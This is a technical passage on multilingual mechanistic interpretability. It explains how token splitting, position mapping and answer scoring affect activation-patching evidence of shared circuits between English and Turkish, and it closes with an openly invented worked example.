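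When scores are signed, as in the formula above, effects within a span can still cancel. For example, effects of 0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1 on the four tokens of "Yunanistan" add up to zero, while "Greece" is a single token with only one effect, so this can't happen.

If the two names in a Turkish pair have the same number of tokens, the researcher can patch the whole span at once instead of choosing between the sum and the maximum of the per-token effects. This gives one measured effect per span, which includes any interaction between the tokens. If the counts differ, it makes sense to report both the sum and the maximum and to treat a head as shared only if it ranks high under both.

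### Comparing heads in English and Chinese

Several studies compare components without mapping positions. In an early one, *The Same but Different*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave BLOOM-560M short English stories and their Chinese translations. In one story, Susan and Mary visit a bar and the text stops after "Susan gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". For 50 examples in each language, they recorded how often each attention head's contribution to the residual stream passed a fixed threshold. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese.

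For comparison, they correlated the English version of this task with an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense, and got 0.48. The right baseline for a claim of sharing is therefore well above zero. Many of the heads that the two English tasks had in common were also active in Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may use these heads for almost anything. The sharing specific to this task is real, but it accounts only for the part of the 0.72 correlation above that baseline.

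They did use positions to work out what the important heads do. They assigned each head to one of five places: the first mention of the repeated name, the token after it, the other name, the second mention, and the last prompt token. These places come in the same order in both languages, although the Chinese sentence puts "snack" before "gave" and ends on the verb, while the English ends on "to". Most heads had the same job at the same place in both languages. This is better evidence than the correlation, and the comparison was possible because every name was a single token and the differences in word order fell between the five places.

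The past-tense task needed another approach because Chinese verbs don't change for tense. In English, "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" should be completed with "walked", and swapping the two time words changes the answer to "walk", so patching between these prompts shows which heads carry tense information. In Chinese, both prompts have the same answer, so patching has no difference to measure. Zhang and colleagues used information flow routes, a method that uses a single run to calculate how much each component adds to the residual stream. It needs no contrasting prompt, but they note that it tends to find larger circuits with more generic components, which could inflate the overlap between languages.

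In Qwen2-0.5B, many early heads were active in both languages, but hardly any heads in layers 19 and 20 were often active in Chinese. One of them, L19H4, was frequently active in English and promoted past-tense forms. The researchers then switched off groups of components at every position, which tests their importance without a mapping:

| Switched off | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
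| L19H4 and L19H5 | present-tense verbs rise 83 places | correct verb rises 5 places |
| Three heads that copy the verb | past-tense verbs fall 142 places | verbs fall 202 places |
| Feed-forward blocks from layer 20 on | correct top prediction falls from 58% to 18% | 25% to 24% |

The places are a word's average rank among the model's predictions. The copying heads matter in both languages, while the past-tense heads and the late feed-forward blocks matter mostly in English. The Chinese results are less certain because the model's top prediction was right for only a quarter of the verbs to begin with.

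### Comparing features when words are in fragments

Harrasse and colleagues compared features instead of heads. They trained transcoders, which replace a model's feed-forward blocks with a much larger set of features that are easier to interpret, and drew an attribution graph of the features behind each answer. Each link in the graph runs from a feature at one token position to a feature at another. To compare languages, they grouped features with similar meanings by hand, such as a group for men and women, and looked for the same groups in each language's graph, ignoring token positions.

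They also scored how multilingual each feature is, with

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of language $l$ among the texts in which feature $f$ is active. The score is highest when the feature is active equally often in all five languages. A feature counts as active in a text if it fires on at least one of its 16 tokens, so a word in four fragments counts no more than a whole word. Fixing the length in tokens brings the tokenizer back in, though. At the tokens per word that they report, 16 tokens hold about ten English words but only eight Arabic ones, so a feature for some concept has fewer chances to fire in Arabic. The bias is tiny. For a feature equally common in English and Arabic words, the score over those two languages would be 0.99 of its maximum.

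Fragmentation has a larger effect on the graphs. The Arabic for "the radar" becomes three tokens, roughly "al-r", "ad" and "ar". Harrasse and colleagues classify 89 per cent of Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58 per cent of English ones. They measured the weak links from Arabic tokens at the token embeddings, before the model has combined the fragments into words. A fragment such as "ad" could hardly indicate a meaning at that stage. The link from the assembled word may be as strong as in English.

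Pruning can then remove weak links from the graphs, which keep only the features that together account for 80 per cent of the effect on the answer. In a model trained on 90 per cent English text, the group of features for men and women was absent from the Arabic graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "men" is', though it appeared in the graphs for most other languages. Adding these features to the Arabic run restored the right answer, so the later layers could use the group even though it was missing from the graph.

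### Swapping features at positions counted from the end

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, exchanged feature values between languages. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out their reasoning. For each token, a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a vector into features) selected 128 active features. Where a feature was active in both languages, the researchers replaced its value in one run with its value from the other and left everything else unchanged.

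Swapping requires a position in each text, and positions are counted backwards from the last token of the reasoning, from offset −1 to −500. The effect is measured only at offset −1, as the change in the model's predictions for the next token. The table gives the range of shared features over the layers tested and the disruption per swapped feature in one layer of each model, multiplied by 1,000. In the controls, the values came from a different problem or were shuffled among the shared features.

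| Model and layer | Features active in both languages | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 29 | 13–51% | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 24 | 11–62% | 8.1 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 17 | 4–6% | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 21 | 87–96% | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, 15 | 1–17% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

In most rows, values from the same problem did the least damage, so the shared features carry some information about the problem. The exception is Gemma, which shares by far the most features but for which values from a different problem did no more damage than values from the same one. Its high overlap may consist largely of features that are active in any solution. Swapping the values also changed Gemma's most probable next token in 18 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, so features can be active in both languages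 even if their values are not interchangeable.

Matching tokens by their distance from the end complicates these results. At offset −1, both texts have usually just stated the answer and ended a sentence, but further back the match becomes arbitrary. If a Russian solution uses 1.5 tokens for every English one, the step 20 tokens from the end in English is 30 tokens from the end in Russian, and the step 200 tokens back is 300 back. The solutions also aren't translations of each other, so they may contain different steps. These mismatches reduce the number of features active in both texts, which makes the languages look less alike. Swaps hundreds of tokens before the end may make them look more alike, because such swaps may barely affect the last prediction whatever they contain, and a small disruption counts as interchangeability. The main figures average over all offsets, so they don't show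 how much each effect contributes.

Many of the most consistently shared features fire on the full stop or colon just before the answer, partly because the researchers selected features at the last reasoning token, where such punctuation is common. They acknowledge that sharing is strongest near the transition to the answer, not in the middle of the reasoning. A second autoencoder, trained to give similar features for the same problem in every language, increased the measured similarity in nearly every layer but reduced the disruption in only 39 of 78.

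### One head acting on different words

Studies that ignore positions count a head as shared if it is important in both languages. The head may still be doing different work in each. Imagine a head that writes to the last prompt token in both France prompts but takes its information from the country in English and from the word for "capital" in Turkish:

| What the researcher measures | English | Turkish |
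|---|---|---|
| Effect of the head, positions ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of its output at the last prompt token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of what it reads from the country | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of what it reads from the relation | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row would count as perfect agreement. The second row includes a position, but only the one where the head writes, and many heads that matter for the answer write to the last prompt token in any language. Only the last two rows show the difference, and they require spans. Adding up a head's attention weights within each span takes less compute, and Gidi and colleagues made a similar check for pronouns and infinitives, but attention weights don't measure effects.

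Something similar happens in factual recall. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied two-step questions, such as the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. The researchers started from the answer and used gradients to estimate which heads and neurons contributed to it, then did the same for the components that fed into those. They ranked heads on 100 questions per language, and seven of the top ten were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. The model has 784 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.13 heads on average.

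One of the shared heads picked up "America" in English and "Canada" in Italian. A count of shared heads would treat this as agreement, even though the model goes wrong there in Italian. Labelled spans might not have exposed the error either, because neither country appears in the prompt and the head could be reading from the same name in both languages. The researchers had to look at what the head passed on. When they strengthened the neurons for America and suppressed those for Canada in the Italian run, the model answered "Washington".

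Sun and colleagues also retrained only the 40 top-ranked heads on Japanese questions. Accuracy in the seven other languages rose by 2.3 percentage points on average, which they take as a sign that the heads belong to a shared mechanism. But accuracy still rose by 1.5 points when they retrained the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead, so much of the improvement didn't depend on retraining the top-ranked heads.

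Counting the heads that two languages share can also miss similarities. A model could do the same job with one head in English and a different head in Turkish, and the overlap would be zero. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model of the same architecture. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so they labelled positions by their role in the sentence and matched heads by what each head did at the repeated name, the other name and the last prompt token. Both models had heads that detect the repetition, heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and heads that copy the other name.

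## Testing whether a result depends on the position mapping

A patch that fails at one token may succeed at the next, so a single success rate is weak evidence about two languages until the researcher has varied the mapping. In each check here, the researcher changes only the language, the position or the tokenization, then patches again and compares scores for an answer. Tokenizers split answers too, so the researcher first has to decide how to score them.

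### Scoring answers that split differently

"Paris" may be one token in both English and Turkish, but Athens is "Atina" in Turkish, which a tokenizer might split into "At" and "ina". A score based on the probability of "At" alone also rises when the model is about to write "Atlanta". Similarly, if the expected answer is "organ" and the tokenizer splits "organizer" into "organ" and "izer", a patch that makes the model write "organizer" is scored as a full success. Short fragments begin more words than long ones, so this error tends to inflate measured success in languages whose words are finely split.

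A single first token can also miss correct answers. Dumas and colleagues therefore summed over a set $W$ of all the tokens that can start a word for concept $C$ in language $\ell$:

$$P(C^\ell) = \sum_{t \in W(C^\ell)} P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

The words came from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so the French answers for "shop" included "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". The beginning of a word also counts, such as "Kat" for the German "Katze" ("cat"), so the score also rises when the model is about to write "Katalog". A language with more synonyms in BabelNet has more accepted answers, which can raise its score before any patching.

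*When Meanings Meet* instead lets the model write the whole word and counts exact matches, which separates "organ" from "organizer". But exact matching rejects good answers, such as "foreigner" where the dataset has "outlander", as well as the right word in the wrong grammatical form. Errors of form made up a larger share in Russian than in the other output languages, probably because Russian words have many forms. A Turkish run might similarly produce "Paris'tir" ("is Paris") instead of "Paris". Exact matching can therefore make languages with many endings seem to share less, unless the researcher accepts the name with any valid ending.

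The probability of a whole word is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it, but it still depends on how the tokenizer splits the word. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (2025) cites an estimate that a model can give the same word 2.7 times less probability as two tokens than as one. If a patch makes an answer five times as likely, its probability might rise by 0.40 as one token, from 0.10 to 0.50, but by only 0.15 as two tokens, from 0.037 to 0.185. The change in log-probability is the same in both cases, so it is the fairer measure across languages. A large relative rise can still leave the old answer more likely than the new one, so it also helps to read a sample of the generated answers.

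### Patching from the target language into itself

Next, the researcher replaces the English source prompt with a Turkish one and keeps everything else the same. To test a patch from "France" into "Almanya'nın başkenti" ("Germany's capital"), the researcher also patches from "Fransa'nın başkenti" ("France's capital"), with the same destination, layers and score. The result estimates the upper limit on how well any patch can work at that position. Zhou and colleagues published one such comparison, between same-language vectors and rotated English vectors.

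| Turkish into Turkish | English into Turkish | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The position or the score doesn't work, so the test says nothing about sharing |
| High | Low | The Turkish run can't use the English vector, or the vector comes from the wrong English token |
| High | High | The Turkish run can use the English vector |
| Low | High | The English vector probably contains something the Turkish one lacks, such as the finished answer |

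A patch from English into English can help interpret the second row. If patching the vector at "France" into "The capital of Germany is" also leaves the answer unchanged, the researcher may have taken the vector from the wrong token or layer.

The last row is possible because of the difference in word order, which can let a cross-language result exceed the supposed ceiling.

A source prompt in the model's strongest language cannot replace one in the target language. *When Meanings Meet* used prompts that copy an English word as a strong baseline, but when the output language was Russian or Chinese, vectors from these prompts did no better than vectors averaged over other languages.

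### Moving the patch by one token or to another word

If the ceiling is reasonably high, the researcher can write the same vector one token before and one token after the mapped position. If "Almanya" is split into "Al", "man" and "ya" and followed by an apostrophe, this means patching at "man" and at the apostrophe instead of "ya". A clear peak at "ya" supports the mapping. A higher score at the apostrophe suggests that later tokens get information about the country from that position. If the score hardly changes between positions, the patch's effect may have little to do with the name.

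This test has to cover several layers. In Ravisankar and colleagues' experiment, testing only one layer could have made either the final colon or the space after it look like the better position, depending on the layer.

Patching results from early layers are harder to interpret when a word is split into several tokens. *From Tokens to Words* reports that in layers 1 and 2, the last token of a split word attends more to the tokens before it than a single-token word does, but in later layers it attends less. A vector written to "man" in the first layers may therefore reach "ya" through the model's normal attention, so a successful patch at "man" doesn't mean that it is the better position.

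The same shift in tokens can also cover different amounts of text in different languages. In Turkish, one token before "ya" is still inside the country's name, but in English, one token before an unsplit "Germany" is the word "of". A flatter curve in Turkish may only reflect this difference, so the researcher should also shift the patch by a whole word.

Patching the wrong word tests two different things, depending on which end of the patch is wrong:

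- **Wrong source.** The researcher copies the vector at "capital" over "ya". This vector contains nothing about France, which comes later in the English prompt. The difference between the scores for Paris and Berlin may still rise, because the patch removes information about Germany and makes Berlin less likely. That rise shows how much damage alone contributes.
- **Wrong destination.** The researcher copies the vector at "France" over "kent", part of the Turkish word for "capital". If the model then answers "Paris", later layers may be finding the country by its content wherever it stands. This is compatible with sharing, but the success is no evidence that "France" and "ya" have matching roles.

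### Splitting the same word into more tokens

English and Turkish differ in grammar and training data as well as tokenization. To isolate tokenization, a researcher can supply the tokens directly and split the English word "Germany" into "Ger" and "many", which leaves the text and its language unchanged. If patching at the last token works much worse for the split word, splitting may also explain a similar shortfall in Turkish. If the split makes no difference, the Turkish shortfall needs another explanation.

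Forced splits are unusual input, and the model sometimes fails to recognise the word. Busigin and Pinter used cosine similarity in layer 30 of Llama 2 7B to compare the vector at the end of a split word with the vector of the same word as one token. The similarity was 0.94 for "fo" + "lder" but only 0.51 for "fo" + "od". The model's top prediction for the next token matched that for the unsplit word 78 per cent of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and 24 per cent of the time among the lowest fifth. A failed patch into a bad split may mean only that the model can't recognise the word, so the researcher should first check that the unpatched prompt still leads to "Berlin".

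The result can also depend on which layers are patched. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vector at the last token of a failed split with the one at the last token of a successful split. This closed 80 per cent of the gap between the two by layer 2 for words split into two tokens, but only by layer 6 for words split into six. A test that takes vectors from split words at layer 3 may therefore compare a short word whose tokens the model has already combined with a long word whose tokens it is still combining.

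Models recover many re-split words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed models text as single characters and compared their internal vectors with the embeddings of the ordinary tokens. A substantial fraction of the ordinary tokens could be recovered from these vectors, and the same was true when the text was split at random. This measure may overstate recovery, because it counts a token even if it appears outside the word it belongs to.

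*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models cope well with unusual splits. Their base versions also register the meaning but don't continue the text fluently. Many patching experiments use base models and score the continuation, so a forced split could lower the score even if the model has identified the country. The split and unsplit prompts therefore each need their own unpatched baseline.

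English may also be too easy a test. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, re-split whole prompts in 27 languages and gave them to three instruction-tuned models. Averaged over six tasks, performance fell by these percentages relative to ordinary tokenization:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
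| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 21 |

English was comparatively stable, and languages with more tokens per word were more sensitive to how words were split. A control that splits only English words may therefore underestimate the effect of splitting in Turkish. Re-splitting the Turkish words too would help, but in some languages words can hardly be split further. Ghosh and Jyothi excluded nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their words almost into single characters.

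On one of the tasks, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test with splits whose token counts were within 5 per cent of the original. Most of the loss remained, so longer input was not the main cause of the losses. Where a word is split evidently matters, so two Turkish names with three tokens each may still behave differently.

They also tested how well the models' vectors match translations by taking the vector at the last token of each sentence and finding the sentence in another language with the most similar vector. In all three models, re-splitting the text into different tokens, without changing any letters, made the correct translation harder to find. A researcher who saw only the result after re-splitting might conclude that the languages share less.

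Changing the tokenizer before training has a comparable effect. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares models whose tokenizers have the same vocabulary size but cover 419, 20, five or two languages, so each language gets more of the vocabulary when there are fewer of them. Translations generally had more similar vectors in the early and middle layers when the tokenizer covered fewer languages, but for Chinese, similarity decreased from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. These models also learned different weights, so the comparison is less direct than re-splitting a word in one model.

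None of these studies combined re-splitting with patching between languages. They make it likely that tokenization affects such patches, but not by how much.

### Breaking results down by token count

A researcher can break the results down by token count without new runs. Suppose patching from English succeeds for 80 per cent of one-token names and 50 per cent of two-token names in both Dutch and Turkish. If 80 per cent of the Dutch names and 20 per cent of the Turkish names are single tokens, and the rest are two tokens, the overall success rates are 74 and 56 per cent. This difference comes entirely from the mix of names, so it disappears when the researcher compares names with the same number of tokens.

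*Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology*, a study of how strongly words are linked to pitch in different languages, represented each split word by its last token. It then repeated the analysis on words with no more than a given number of tokens. As the share of split words fell, the measured link grew stronger in most languages, so the original estimates were probably somewhat low. The main conclusion about language types didn't change.

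Breaking down the results can also show which part of a word causes problems. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) scored word pairs with few and many subwords separately for BERT and two other older models. For BERT, it also left out the first or the last subword before averaging, and the results suggested that the first was less useful. A patching study could leave one subword unpatched at a time.

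Names that split into more tokens also tend to be less common, so a drop for these names may partly reflect how rarely they appeared in the model's training data. If forcing common names to split into more tokens produces a similar drop, frequency is a less likely explanation.

### Repeating the analysis under a second mapping

The second mapping should test the same thing as the first. Patching at the last token of a country's name and patching at all of its tokens both test whether the run can use a vector for the country. Patching at the last prompt token tests something else, so a different result there doesn't count against the first mapping. Dumas and colleagues could get the model to produce the source word in the target's output language by patching at one of these positions but not the other, and both results were informative.

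Zhou and colleagues measured different amounts of similarity between languages depending on which of three pooling rules they used. But similarity rose with the amount of training data under all three, so this finding doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

Researchers can draw the same distinction in a patching study. Suppose one mapping gives success rates of 40 per cent for Turkish and 60 per cent for German, and a second gives 70 and 85 per cent. Both results support the claim that English vectors work better in German than in Turkish, but not a precise figure for how much is shared. If the second mapping reverses the order of the languages, the researcher should report both results and make no claim about the order. Choosing the second mapping in advance prevents the researcher from searching for one that agrees with the first.

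### Comparing differences with the noise floor

When researchers patch within each language and compare the resulting circuits, the circuits will differ somewhat even if the model uses the same mechanism in every language. Repeating the experiment in one language with new prompts shows how much difference to expect from noise. Researchers should compare the overlap between languages with the overlap between these repeated runs instead of with perfect agreement.

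*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured it for a copying task in five English models. The task gives the model a sequence of words, repeats the beginning, and asks for the word that came next. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition, each from newly drawn sequences. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

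$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Model | Same band, repeated draws | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In the largest model, circuits for common and rare words overlap by 0.366, but two circuits for the same kind of word overlap by only 0.385. The 0.366 alone is therefore not evidence that the model treats common and rare words differently. The gaps between the two kinds of overlap are statistically reliable but very small, and the paper estimates that detecting gaps of this size takes two to five draws per condition. A study with one circuit for English and one for Turkish cannot measure how much circuits for the same language vary.

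The paper then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. Connections found for only one frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. Only 1 to 2 per cent of these connections turned up consistently in repeated draws. To check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use different components for two rules, and the method detected the difference. They therefore attribute the apparent specialization mostly to the extraction method.

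Researchers comparing English and Turkish can use the same transfer test, running each language's circuit on the other's prompts. But the paper gives each connection one score for all token positions, so it can't show how much noise a position mapping adds. To measure that noise, a researcher could align two differently worded Turkish prompts by the rule used between English and Turkish, then compare their maps.

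Baselines can also differ between languages. In the middle layer, Zhou and colleagues found a similarity of 0.81 between English and Amharic and 0.80 between English and Uzbek. After shuffling, the similarity was 0.41 for Amharic and 0.25 for Uzbek, so the evidence of shared meaning is considerably weaker for Amharic.

### Long's triangulation rule

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a standard for accepting a claim that a circuit does the same job in several languages. Applied to the capitals, its three requirements are:

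- **Necessity.** Disabling the circuit makes "Paris" clearly less likely in the prompts about France, in every language.
- **Sufficiency.** Copying the circuit's activations from the English prompt about France into the Turkish prompt about Germany moves the answer towards "Paris" by at least a set amount.
- **Invariance.** Copying them into the Turkish prompt about France changes almost nothing, because both prompts mean the same. Patching components that only signal the language or script must also have little effect.

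The rule runs many such interventions and calculates the share $T$ that turn out as predicted. With $T_\ell$ for the share when the target prompt is in language $\ell$, it accepts the claim only if

$$T \ge \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \min_\ell T_\ell \ge \eta$$

so good results in English can't make up for failures in Turkish. To set the threshold $\eta$, the researcher runs the procedure on random circuits and chooses a value that few of them reach. The circuits don't have to consist of the same components in every language, as long as they respond to the interventions in the same way.

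Long has not tested the rule. The paper describes an experiment with Gemma, Llama, Mistral and a translation model and lists expected outcomes, but reports no results.

The paper also does not specify a position mapping. It acknowledges that tokens and positions may not match between languages, and proposes a learned map that converts activations from one language's circuit to the other's. In an example about gender in translation, it marks the span that carries the gender cue in each language but gives no rule for pairing the tokens in those spans, so the researcher has to supply one.

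A bad pairing can make the rule reject a circuit that the languages share. If the patch goes to a token that later layers ignore, nothing changes, so it passes the invariance test but fails the sufficiency test. A learned map can cause the opposite error, acceptance of a circuit that the languages don't share, by turning English activations into whatever makes the Turkish run pass. Long fits the map on separate examples, which keeps it from memorizing the test items but doesn't prevent this error. Running the procedure with deliberately wrong positions, as well as with random circuits, would help reveal both problems.

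### A complete example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The source prompt is "The capital of France is", and the target prompt is "Almanya'nın başkenti", with the tokens "Al", "man", "ya", an apostrophe, "nın", "baş", "kent" and "i". The researcher uses 100 pairs of countries whose Turkish target names all have three tokens, and scores complete answers:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Paris}) - \log P(\text{Berlin}), \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{Germany}}}{\Delta_{\text{France}} - \Delta_{\text{Germany}}}$$

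$\Delta_{\text{Germany}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{France}}$ come from unpatched Turkish prompts about the two countries. If they are −4 and 4, and patching raises the value for the Germany prompt to −0.8, the recovery $R$ is 3.2/8 = 0.40, and Berlin is still more likely than Paris.

The researcher patches the last prompt token only in layer 20 of 32, because patching it through the last layer would replace the prediction. The other patches run from layer 5 to the last layer.

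| Mapping | English into Turkish | Verdict from this figure alone | Turkish into Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token: "is" to "i" | 0.85 | Almost fully shared | 0.90 |
| Last token before the space: "France" to "nın" | 0.10 | Hardly shared | 0.12 |
| Last token of the name: "France" to "ya" | 0.40 | Partly shared | 0.55 |
| Every token of the name: "France" to "Al", "man" and "ya" | 0.72 | Mostly shared | 0.80 |

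The same model and the same countries lead to four different conclusions. The Turkish ceiling rules out the one at "nın", where even a Turkish vector achieves only 0.12, so the low English score there is not evidence for or against sharing. At "ya", the Turkish vector also recovers only 0.55, so more of the shortfall comes from the position than from the language.

Further controls test the other three verdicts:

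| Control | Recovery | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token of "The Eiffel Tower is in", into "i" | 0.80 | The 0.85 mostly reflects a finished answer, not shared processing of countries |
| "France" to "man" alone | 0.22 | "ya" is a better position than the token before it |
| "France" to the apostrophe alone | 0.09 | "ya" is a better position than the token after it |
| "France" to "kent" alone | 0.05 | The vector has to be at the country's name |
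| "capital" to "Al", "man" and "ya" | 0.12 | Removing Germany explains little of the 0.72 |
| "France" in "France's capital is", to "Al", "man" and "ya" | 0.66 | Most of the 0.72 doesn't require a vector that has already read the question |

The researcher then patches from English into English. With "Germany" as one token, recovery is 0.86. When the researcher forces "Germany" into three tokens and patches only the last, recovery drops to 0.56, although the unpatched model still answers "Berlin". Splitting alone therefore lowers recovery by 0.30. The difference in recovery between unsplit English and the Turkish "ya" is 0.46, so splitting could account for about two-thirds of it.

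Adding shorter Turkish names gives the same picture:

| Tokens in the Turkish name | Last token patched | Every token patched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The two mappings are identical for one-token names. For longer names, recovery falls only if the researcher leaves some tokens unpatched. The "partly shared" conclusion therefore came mainly from the last-token mapping, and the evidence favours the conclusion from patching every token.

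Recovery is still lower with English vectors (0.72) than with Turkish ones (0.80). The researcher divides the 100 country pairs into five sets of 20 and calculates recovery for each. It ranges from 0.60 to 0.83 with English vectors and from 0.69 to 0.92 with Turkish ones. With this much variation, a difference of 0.08 is too small to show that English vectors work less well than Turkish ones in the Turkish run.

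Other control results would have changed the conclusion. If the split "Germany" had stayed at 0.86, splitting could not have explained the low figure at "ya", and a difference in how the model handles Turkish names would have been more likely. If "capital" had recovered 0.60 when written over the whole name, most of the 0.72 would have come from erasing Germany. If English vectors had recovered only 0.20 with every token patched, while Turkish vectors recovered 0.80, that would have been good evidence that the Turkish run can't use the English vector for a country.
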